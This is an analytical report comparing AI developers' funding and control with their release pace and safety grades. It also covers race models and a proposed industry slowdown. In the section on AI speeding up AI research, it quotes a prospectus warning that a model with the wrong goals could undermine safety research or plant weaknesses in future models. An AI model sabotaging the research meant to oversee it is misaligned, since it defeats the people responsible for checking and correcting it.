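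The pace then slowed. Midjourney released version 6 in December 2023 and version 7 in April 2025, with one smaller update in between. It rebuilt the model for version 7, so the sixteen months may have been deliberate refinement. But the company opened version 7 for testing before it was complete, and some standard tools, such as enlarging an image, still relied on version 6 for a while. Midjourney often releases unfinished models and improves them with its users' help, so it is patient about growth but not especially reluctant to launch.

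Version 7 also appeared less than two weeks after OpenAI added a much better image generator to ChatGPT. OpenAI's tool was especially good at following detailed instructions and putting readable text in pictures, and more than 130 million people used it in its first week or so. Midjourney could not reach that many people, and many of them no longer needed a separate subscription for simple images. This might have alarmed a company valued on its growth, but Midjourney needed only enough customers who preferred its style.

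Midjourney also took its time over video. OpenAI showed its video generator Sora in February 2024, and Midjourney released its first video model in June 2025. The model turned a still image into a five-second clip without sound, though Google had released a model that generated sound with its videos a month earlier. Midjourney offered its model from $10 a month and kept the distinctive look that its users liked.

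In August 2025 Meta agreed to license Midjourney's technology for future models and products. When the deal was announced, Holz repeated that Midjourney was independent and had no investors. Licensing let Midjourney bring in money from a much richer rival without selling any of the company, although neither side published the terms.

Copyright lawsuits may be the greatest threat to Midjourney's independence. Disney and Universal sued it in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery followed in September. A company with few reserves and no wealthy shareholders could have to raise capital after a large judgment, even if its subscriptions were profitable. Midjourney's critics would say that it saved money by training on artists' work without paying for it, and that these savings helped it work slowly.

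### Apple's late assistant

Apple has no controlling founder, but it has more than enough money to develop AI without new investors. In its 2025 financial year it spent about $90 billion buying back its own shares, roughly seven times its capital investment. In June 2024 it announced a version of its assistant Siri that would understand personal information and act across apps. It advertised the unfinished features with new iPhones, then postponed them in March 2025. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, later said the first design had worked but was not reliable enough, so engineers had moved to a new one. In January 2026 Apple turned to Google's Gemini models as the basis for its own. Apple chose public embarrassment over shipping a faulty assistant, which is some evidence of patience. But it would not have advertised the features if it had planned to wait, and it probably would not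 have needed Google's models if its own had been good enough. The delay was mostly a failure, which Apple was wealthy enough to survive.

### How much computing does patience require?

Midjourney chose a field in which models were cheap to train. Holz told The Register in 2022 that one attempt at training an image model cost around $50,000 and that a good model took several attempts, perhaps as many as twenty. That comes to about $1 million at most, which a few thousand subscribers could cover in a year. He also said that most of the computing went on producing images for users. Those costs rise and fall with the number of paying customers, so they are much less risky than paying for a data centre in advance.

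DeepSeek's early models were more expensive but still within reach of a rich hedge fund. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for V3, the base model for R1, at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments, staff and chip purchases. 虎嗅网 cites an estimate that its total stock of chips is equivalent to about 20,000 Nvidia H800s, while an analyst quoted by ChinaTalk guessed that it had more than 50,000 chips of the same generation.

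A gigawatt is far beyond either figure. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, estimated in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centres cost $50 billion to $60 billion. DeepSeek might pay less with Chinese chips or rented buildings, but ChinaTalk put High-Flyer's value at only $8 billion. Liang could fund clever research by himself, but not computing on that scale.

Liang could not spend unlimited money even if he had it. Semafor compares DeepSeek's $7.4 billion with recent funding rounds of $65 billion at Anthropic and $122 billion at OpenAI. It cites an analyst who saw no point in DeepSeek matching American computing budgets while its access to American chips was so limited. Export controls therefore reduced Liang's need for capital, and some of his apparent restraint came from a shortage of chips to buy.

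Sutskever's plan depends on research staying cheap for longer. He told Patel that companies with larger budgets spend much of their computing power on serving customers, so their advantage in computing power for research is smaller than it looks. He also pointed out that the researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, used no more than 64 chips in any one experiment. In the leaked transcript, Liang similarly compares the search for a way to make models learn continually to a "lucky dip" that needs ideas and very few chips.

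DeepSeek's history suggests that this approach stops working when a company tries to turn a new idea into a model that competes with the best. A small team can look for the idea cheaply, but building the model takes much more computing power. All the money Safe Superintelligence is known to have raised would have paid for only about seven weeks of Anthropic's computing in the spring of 2026. If Sutskever finds the method he is looking for, he may need far more capital just when he has something valuable to hold back from release.

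Midjourney may face a milder version of the same problem. When it launched its video model, it charged about eight times as much computing time for a video as for an image, and Holz wants to move on to simulated worlds that respond to users in real time. Those would need much more computing than pictures do, and either subscribers would have to pay for it or Holz would have to find the money elsewhere.

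## Do companies free of investor pressure release less often or test more carefully?

Between January 2025 and November 2026, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, which mostly paid for their own AI work, released fewer flagship models than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which needed outside money. There is little sign that they used the extra time to test more carefully than their rivals. Expert reviewers gave their best safety grades to Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that released most often.

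### Counting flagship releases

The table counts new numbered versions of each company's top model, and any other model the company launched as its most capable. It leaves out smaller models, editions for special tasks such as coding, updates that kept the same number, and models open only to selected customers. Most dates up to June 2026 come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, and later ones come mainly from the companies' announcements. A few dates are approximate, so the gaps between releases are in weeks.

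| | Flagships counted | Number | Median gap | Founder has voting control | Needed outside money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | GPT-4.5 (Feb 2025), o3 (Apr), GPT-5 (Aug), 5.1 (Nov), 5.2 (Dec), 5.4 (Mar 2026), 5.5 (Apr), 5.6 (Jul), GPT-6 Astra (Sep), 6.2 Astra (Nov) | 10 | 10 weeks | No | Yes |
| **Anthropic** | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 2025), Opus 4 (May), 4.1 (Aug), 4.5 (Nov), 4.6 (Feb 2026), 4.7 (Apr), 4.8 (May), Fable 5 (Jun), 5.1 (by Sep), 5.2 (Nov) | 10 | 10 weeks | Only since November 2026 | Yes |
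| **xAI** | Grok 3 (Feb 2025), 4 (Jul), 4.1 (Nov), 4.20 (Feb 2026), 4.3 (Apr), 4.5 (Jul), 4.6 (Aug) | 7 | 12 weeks | Yes | Until the merger with SpaceX in February 2026 |
| **Google** | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 2025), 3 Pro (Nov), 3.1 Pro (Feb 2026), 4 Argon (Oct), 4 Carbon (Nov) | 5 | 23 weeks | Yes | Sold shares from June 2026, by choice |
| **DeepSeek** | R1 (Jan 2025), V3.1 (Aug), V3.2 (Dec), V4 (Apr 2026) | 4 | 21 weeks | Yes | Took none until June 2026 |
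| **Meta** | Llama 4 (Apr 2025), Muse Spark (Apr 2026), Muse Wonder (Oct) | 3 | 40 weeks | Yes | Announced share sales in October 2026 |

The three companies that depended on outside money for all or much of the period had the shortest gaps between flagship releases. If funding had nothing to do with pace, there would be a 1 in 20 chance of this happening. The evidence is weaker than those odds suggest, because there are many ways to divide six companies into two groups and some will match the ranking by luck. Voting control matches the ranking less closely. Elon Musk controls xAI and Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, but xAI released more than twice as many flagships as Meta.

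The pattern also depends on which releases are counted. Google launched no new top model between February and October 2026, but its release notes for those months list four numbered versions of Flash, its smaller and cheaper series. Counting every new version number, whatever the model's size, would cut Google's median gap between releases from 23 weeks to 9, and OpenAI's from 10 to about 7. LMMarketCap's *AI Model Release Tracker*, which counts every variant, puts Google ahead of Anthropic. Over the 180 days to early November 2026, it lists 32 releases for OpenAI, 18 for Google, 16 for Anthropic, 9 for Meta and 7 for DeepSeek.

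Frequent launches can also be a way of refining a product. GPT-5.1 scored 149.8 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, compared with 150.0 for GPT-5. OpenAI had mainly made the model friendlier and better at following instructions, but the release still adds as much to a count of launches as any other.

### Why were some companies faster?

Investors' impatience is only one possible reason for frequent releases. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) used a similar rule to count major models released in the year to June 2026. It found six from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, four from Google and two from DeepSeek. It counted none from Meta, but it missed Muse Spark. Anthropic's yearly rate had roughly tripled since 2023, and OpenAI's had more than doubled.

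The article's favoured explanation is that engineers at both companies use their own AI coding tools to build the next model, so each release speeds up the next. It acknowledges that more funding, better management or a decision to ship more often would produce the same pattern on a chart.

Money can also speed up a company without any pressure from investors. OpenAI and Anthropic raised more than almost anyone else, and they could spend the money on more training runs and staff. A founder with as much money and no investors might have released just as many models.

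Google's rush in late 2026 also has at least two explanations. It launched Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October and a stronger model, Carbon, four weeks later. By 1 December it had announced that it would withdraw Argon, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Alphabet had started selling shares that summer, which fits the theory that companies hurry when they need capital. But Google would have had good reason to hurry even if it had not sold shares, because in early September Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, had ranked it seventh among developers, behind Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceX and two Chinese start-ups.

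### How reviewers grade safety

The most thorough comparison of safety practices is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute campaigns on AI risk, but it leaves the grading to seven outside experts, among them the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. They reviewed evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including how companies assess risks, what their published safety rules require and how openly they share information.

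Each expert graded the areas they knew about, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the six areas. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Points, July 2026 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| **OpenAI** | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
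| **Google** | C | C | 2.01 | C+ |
| **Meta** | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| **xAI** | D | F | 0.65 | D- |
| **DeepSeek** | D | F | 0.47 | F |

Meta and DeepSeek launched the fewest flagship models and got poor grades. In risk assessment, the area closest to testing, DeepSeek got an F and Meta a D+. But companies that released often did not reliably get good grades either, since xAI was one of them and did nearly as badly as DeepSeek.

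The index measures what companies disclose better than what they do. Most of its evidence is public, so a developer that tested for months but published nothing would get a low grade. The institute also surveyed companies, but xAI and DeepSeek did not respond. DeepSeek has published no safety framework, but neither have two other Chinese developers, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai, which scored 0.87 and 0.88. DeepSeek's grade probably reflects Chinese companies' disclosure habits more than Liang Wenfeng's freedom from investors.

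Overall grades are also a partly circular test of corporate control, because one of the 37 indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore earn points for the arrangements whose effects we want to measure. The risk assessment grades avoid this problem, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all have the same grade there.

Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports large differences in how leading models act as agents, with the worst results from open-weight models, which anyone can download. DeepSeek gives its models away in this form. Liang made that choice himself and turned investors away partly to protect it, so his freedom from investors may have kept a less safe policy in place.

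### Safety reports and testing times

Developers usually describe their safety tests in a document called a system card or model card. Anthropic has regularly published a long one on launch day. OpenAI did the same for GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5, but not for GPT-4.1, a coding model that it said was not at the frontier.

The companies with secure founders were slower to publish safety information in 2025. Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published a model card. xAI published its card for Grok 4 about six weeks after launch. Meta's card for Llama 4 covered its tests for weapons, hacking and child safety in a few paragraphs. DeepSeek released R1 in January without safety results and added some when the journal *Nature* published its paper that September.

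Companies seldom say how long they test, and most of the known figures are about OpenAI. The company spent six months making GPT-4 safer before launching it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models. METR, an outside evaluator, had three weeks to test o3.

OpenAI needed investors' money throughout those years, but by 2025 it had gained several close rivals, so competition explains the shorter testing at least as well as funding does. OpenAI could still take more time when it saw a serious danger. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it slowed Astra's release to add safety testing.

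Within a single company, longer gaps between releases sometimes came with more testing. Google took nearly eight months to follow Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, and said the new model's safety evaluations were the company's most comprehensive so far. Meta took a year to replace Llama 4, and the index's reviewers credited it with more internal and outside evaluations, though none for manipulation. But neither company surpassed OpenAI or Anthropic in risk assessment, and Meta had spent much of that year hiring a new team.

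Even the best-graded companies had large gaps in their testing. None of the nine companies in the index ran trials to measure how much its flagship model would help a person do serious harm. Hardly any let an independent party check their evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had been using the model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it, so a long delay before public launch would not have addressed the risks of internal use.

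### What six companies can and cannot show

Six companies are too few to show whether funding or some other difference between them explains the ranking. DeepSeek is Chinese and short of advanced chips. Meta had lost ground to competitors and lost some of its best researchers. Anthropic's founders believe they need to stay at the frontier to influence how others behave.

Fundraising can also follow a launch instead of causing it. DeepSeek closed its first outside round in June 2026, soon after releasing V4. A company has its best chance of selling shares at a high price just after a strong release, so launches and share sales would fall close together even if no founder rushed a release to please investors.

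Governments also changed some release dates. The Future of Life Institute notes that the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its June release, and that similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model.

The comparison leaves out the most patient companies. The institute chose developers partly from a public ranking of released models, and the table of releases has the same bias. Safe Superintelligence could not appear in either because it has released nothing, and Midjourney is missing because it makes images instead of general-purpose models. A company that ran out of money before releasing anything would also be missing. We can therefore learn from the comparison how secure companies behave once they start releasing general-purpose models, but very little about those that hold back.

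### DeepSeek and xAI before and after new funding

Changes within one company are better evidence, because its country and founder stay the same. DeepSeek's release pace barely changed when it accepted outside money. V4, its last new version before the funding, came 144 days after V3.2, and V4.1-Flash, a cheap model with open weights, came 138 days after V4. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) dates the V4.1-Flash launch to 9 September.

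DeepSeek updated that model on 17 October to improve its coding and reasoning, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026). TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository* (2026) reports that the names of three V5 models had appeared in DeepSeek's published code by the end of the month, but the company had not released them.

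The terms of the June round gave investors little power to hurry Liang, so one would expect a steady pace. Five months is also too short to be sure, because DeepSeek needs time to turn new money into chips and trained models. A burst of releases in 2027 would be hard to interpret, since either the extra computing or the new investors could have caused it. The index is not yet useful here because its evidence stops on 3 June, and DeepSeek had already fallen from a D to an F without any outside shareholders.

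xAI did not slow down after it merged with SpaceX in February 2026 and no longer had to raise its own money. It released flagship models 19 to 20 weeks apart before the merger and 6 to 12 weeks apart afterwards. Part of the difference comes from how xAI numbers its models, because Grok 3 to Grok 4 was a bigger step than Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6.

xAI's safety record got worse over the same months. It dropped from fourth place in the index to seventh and failed to return the survey for the first time. Its grade for governance fell from a D to an F, and its grade for sharing information from a C to a D. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The loss of Musk's co-founders may explain more of the decline than the merger does, but nothing here suggests that secure funding made xAI more careful.

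Anthropic has been listed only since 19 November, too short a time to judge.

### Would shareholders correct a careless founder?

Open MIC, a non-profit that works with investors to hold technology companies to account, thinks founder control is dangerous in AI. Its paper *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (2026) warns of "founder kings" who answer to neither investors nor the public. The paper's main example is SpaceX, where no one could remove Musk from his job without his vote.

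The argument is that someone must be able to step in when a founder neglects safety. Investors have a reason to, because lawsuits and scandals reduce the value of their shares, but they can do little if the founder holds most of the votes. Open MIC points to social media companies, where it thinks protected founders made harmful decisions that nobody could stop. Meta's record gives this some support, since the index's reviewers cite a $375 million jury verdict against the company over children's safety, and Zuckerberg kept his post throughout.

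Defenders of founder control reply that shareholders would use their votes to demand speed rather than care, so a founder who wanted to spend six months on testing would need protection from them. Sam Altman made a similar point when he said OpenAI had to be free to act against its shareholders' interests.

At first look, the grades support Open MIC's argument. At the reviewers' evidence cutoff in June 2026, founders had voting control at Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek, which averaged 1.1 points. Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 2.5. Anthropic's founders did not yet have their majority, and Altman has never had one at OpenAI. If founders generally used their protection from investors to be careful, the companies they control should have the higher average.

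But a non-profit appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust with no financial stake chooses most of Anthropic's, so neither company earned its grade by answering to ordinary shareholders. If their structures helped at all, the help came from bodies that investors do not control. Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, would be a fairer test of Open MIC's remedy, but the index does not cover it.

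Apple, where every share has one vote, provides some evidence of what shareholders want when their votes count. In February 2024, 37.5 percent of votes backed a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. The proposal failed, but that is a lot of support for one that management opposed. The report would not have delayed any product, however. Shareholders also sold Alphabet's stock after Bard's public mistake, so they can punish carelessness once they see it, but they are less likely to notice that a company skipped a test.

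Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Founders had voting control at only two of the four companies, so competition is a likelier cause than share structure. Fortune (2025) reports that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, blames the industry's poor grades on a lack of regulation.

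The reviewers' complaints are mostly about who inside a company can stop a launch. OpenAI's leaders can override their safety advisory group, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation can halt a release. The reviewers could not tell which body at Google could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Meta's framework gives its board no power over releases, and xAI has not named anyone with the authority to decide. Giving shareholders more votes would not fill these gaps, because shareholders normally elect directors once a year and OpenAI, at its recent pace, releases about five flagship models in that time.

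## Can a secure company afford to wait when its rivals do not?

Waiting makes sense if rivals are unlikely to get ahead in the meantime, or if a company that falls behind keeps most of its business. Secure funding and control do little to change either condition, but they help a company survive falling behind. In 2026 the leaders of several AI companies said the industry needed to slow down together, but American antitrust law makes a joint slowdown difficult to arrange.

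### A six-month wait

Suppose a company could release a model today and earn $100 million from it. Six more months of refinement would raise that to $130 million. But if a rival overtakes the company during those months, it gets only 40 percent of the higher figure, or $52 million. If p is the chance that this happens, waiting pays on average when

130 × (1 − p) + 52 × p > 100

This holds as long as p is below about 38 percent. The limit depends heavily on how much a company keeps after a rival overtakes it.

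| Share of the value it keeps | Waiting pays if the chance of losing the lead is below |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 40% | 38% |
| 60% | 58% |
| 77% or more | Any chance |

Votes and cash matter, although they are not in the condition, because the $52 million might take years to arrive. If the company runs out of cash before then, and investors refuse to fund a developer that has fallen behind, it gets nothing. In that case, it should wait only if p is below 23 percent. A chief executive who expected to lose the job after falling behind might also use the 23 percent limit, even at a rich company. So when p is between 23 and 38 percent, a secure company waits and an insecure one releases. Above 38 percent, both should release.

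The example overstates the value of an early release, because a rival can overtake a company that has already launched. If the chance of that were 20 percent, with the same loss of business, an early release would be worth $88 million on average. Waiting would then be worth more on average as long as the chance of losing the lead by waiting was below 54 percent.

The rival also has to decide whether to wait. Suppose p is 20 percent if the rival waits and 60 percent if it releases. Waiting is then worth about $114 million if the rival also waits and $83 million if it doesn't, so each company would wait if it trusted the other to do so. But if a company could earn $120 million by releasing while the other waited, each would do better to release whatever the other did. Both would then release and earn $100 million each, less than if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

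### Racing to the precipice

A rushed AI system could also harm people outside the company. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a race to build the first very powerful AI could end in disaster for everyone.

In the model, n teams compete. Each has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

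A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, teams do not mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. When μ is high, a team gains little by cutting corners, because differences in capability matter more.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. But the team had a 1 in n chance of winning anyway, and its AI would now be more dangerous if it did, which costs ε ÷ n. The gain and the cost balance when

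s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of s = x ÷ (e × n − e + 1), again capped at 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks. If every team knows everyone's capability, the strongest team wins and sets s to its lead over the second-strongest team divided by e.

The table applies these formulas with μ at 2.

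| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, e = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **2 teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **5 teams, e = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more hostility usually raise the danger here. More information also raises it, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A leader who can see a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners than one who can't. But adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

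Secure funding could lower e, because a company that could live comfortably in second place has less to fear from a rival's success. If everyone knows that the leader is 0.3 ahead, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 when e is 1 and 0.6 when e is 0.5. But a founder convinced that competitors would misuse powerful AI has a high e however much money the company has.

All the teams would gain from an agreement they could enforce. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model and gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. If five fully hostile teams know nothing, each can expect 0.08, compared with 0.20 if all five took complete precautions. The paper explores a promise by developers to give away part of any extremely large profits.

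Real companies compete for many smaller prizes and can correct a product after launch. The model fits a race to automate AI research better than a race to release the next version of a chatbot.

### Does danger slow a race down?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its level of safety once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by contrast, two companies can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to the maximum. The highest safe level of capability rises steadily, but more slowly than the companies can advance at full speed. When the danger is low, both companies race, and they cannot sustain a permanent joint slowdown if they both start at the safe limit. Faster safety research does not necessarily end the race, even if it raises that limit almost as fast as the companies can advance.

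*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises research with the same set-up. In that research, high danger rules out permanent racing, but companies find it harder to keep to a slower pace if they can hide their capabilities.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about high danger, finding that competitors race however large the catastrophe would be. Suppose a disaster would hurt both companies equally, whoever caused it, and one company expects the other to launch regardless. Holding back would not protect that company from the disaster, so it can influence only who gets the profits.

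The disagreement seems to depend on whether one company's restraint makes a disaster less likely. If two companies account for all the danger, a pause by either could help a lot, but with six leading American developers and several Chinese ones, a single company's pause may help very little. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same resources among more companies shifts those companies towards speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also describes their work.

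*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is in a competitor's own interest. It argues that the benefits of winning may be smaller than they look, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the six-month example, if the early release prompted the rival to rush its next model, it would be worth less than the $100 million it earned at first.

Some evidence also comes from an experiment with a simplified race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game to compare AI models with people, gives the rules. A safe choice costs money and moves a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moves the player one and a half steps but raises that player's own risk of a setback.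 The race ends after a hidden number of rounds, and whoever is ahead takes the prize.

Falling behind led players to choose unsafe development, as the study's title states. The data did not support the researchers' predictions about the level of risk or players' attitudes to it. We cannot tell from a laboratory game how a chief executive would behave, but Google in early 2023 and Meta in 2025 also hurried once they were behind.

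### How long does a lead last?

Rivals in AI usually catch up within months. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and DeepSeek released a comparable model the following January. In June 2026 Anthropic estimated that many other companies might have models as capable as Claude Mythos within 6 to 12 months, according to the blog post *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). OpenAI may have caught up in only about two months, judging by its August warning about Astra's hacking abilities.

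A six-month wait could therefore use up a developer's whole lead. How much business it then lost would depend on its customers, who can often leave easily. According to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), about 83 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from customers who paid by usage. Those customers could spend less without cancelling a subscription.

Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent, which means that a group of customers was spending about nine times as much as the same group had a year earlier, even counting those who had left. This doesn't prove loyalty, because a business can spend more with Anthropic while increasing its spending with a competitor even faster.

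Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models went through a weak period relative to its rivals' in the third quarter of 2026, when customers disliked several versions of Opus but were impressed by Astra. Anthropic's revenue still grew 45 percent in those three months. He considers that disappointing by Anthropic's standards, though it would be fast growth in most other industries. While the whole market is growing this fast, a developer can lose ground to its rivals and still earn more than before.

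### When AI speeds up AI research

Being late could hurt a company much more if AI does most of the work of building better AI. Suppose capability doubles every year, so a company six months behind has about 71 percent of the leader's capability. If AI shortens the doubling time to three months, the same delay leaves it with 25 percent. If customers also leave, and a company that loses its lead keeps only 10 percent of the value, waiting is worthwhile only when the chance of losing the lead is below 26 percent.

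This process may have begun. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is getting better at building its successors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". It adds that a model with the wrong goals could undermine that work or introduce weaknesses into future models.

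Anthropic expanded these warnings in an amended filing on 2 November. It admitted that it had failed to notice a large acceleration in its research when it happened, and said its models might improve faster than it could develop safeguards, according to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). It expected it might soon reach its safety policy's threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Eight days later, it said it had reached the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

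The company does not plan to let Claude design frontier models without effective human supervision, even if that becomes possible. Sceptics can point out, as IT之家 notes, that a prospectus is partly an advertisement, and that a model about to improve itself would appeal to investors.

The argument applies much more strongly to slow research than to slow releases, because a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one. OpenAI took a bigger competitive risk by pausing training in September than it would have by delaying a launch.

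### The case for coming second

Historically, followers have done better than the race models suggest. In 1993 the marketing researchers Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis examined about 500 brands in 50 product categories and found that almost half of the companies that created a market later failed. The average pioneer held about 10 percent of its market. Companies that led during the market's early growth held about 28 percent and rarely failed, even though they entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. An AI developer is unlikely to have 13 years, but being first does not guarantee success.

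Followers in AI can also save money. A company that waits can learn from published research, hire people who have done the work and avoid its competitors' failed experiments. Prices fall too. According to Stanford University's AI Index, the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5 fell roughly 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Lower prices help less at the frontier, where each new model still needs more computing power than the last.

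Anthropic is the best example of a successful follower. It held back the first Claude in 2022 and released a chatbot four months after OpenAI. Yet by June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put it ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, largely because it had focused on business customers early. Companies that build a model into their own software must retest everything if they switch, so they have a reason to stay with a product that works reliably.

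Axios also warned that the lead might not last, since Google was raising $80 billion to catch up. Anthropic needed enormous sums from investors to overtake OpenAI. Secure funding may be worth more to a company recovering from a late start than to one already ahead.

### Why Anthropic stays at the frontier

Anthropic's leaders have a reason to stay ahead that has little to do with survival. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the aim as a "Race to the Top", in which a careful and successful company makes others adopt its safety practices. Amodei describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. After a few such messages, those companies usually become more interested in those practices.

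He writes that this works best for the leading company, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic could therefore refuse to fall behind even if it had unlimited money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

In June 2026 Anthropic said it supported a pause only if several well-funded developers in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions, Fortune (2026) reports. It expected to slow down or pause if a system for checking compliance existed and others near the frontier verifiably did the same. But Gizmodo also quotes it as acknowledging that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile siloes". Developers that cannot see each other's work have little reason to trust a promise to slow down. The Council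 on Foreign Relations describes the proposal as an extremely complex form of arms control.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Amodei is calling for restraint while running Anthropic, the company that is winning. A joint slowdown would probably suit a leader better than a company still trying to catch up. But it would also suit a leader worried that its rivals were about to cause a disaster, so we cannot judge Amodei's sincerity from Anthropic's position in the race.

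### Asking to slow down together

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies used "Pacing the Frontier" to ask the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that no company could risk slowing down alone.

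In a September essay, Amodei turned this into a plan. Each company would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic promised to do this even if others did not. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Models would keep improving, but companies would take enough time to make them safe.

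Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of the six-month example, he thinks refinement has become more valuable, and he wants to make a rival less likely to use the delay to get ahead.

He also asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Without one, companies that discussed their pace of development might break antitrust law. Sam Altman promised the same day to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He also welcomed federal safety rules, but said OpenAI did not need to wait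 for an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) adds that he accepted that giving more attention to safety would have a downside, but thought it was worth it.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days later, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in a federal court in California. They accused the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. The complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

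The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide on its own to produce less, but competitors who agree to produce less are behaving like a cartel. Huamani reports that the subscribers do not object to each company slowing down on its own for safety, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

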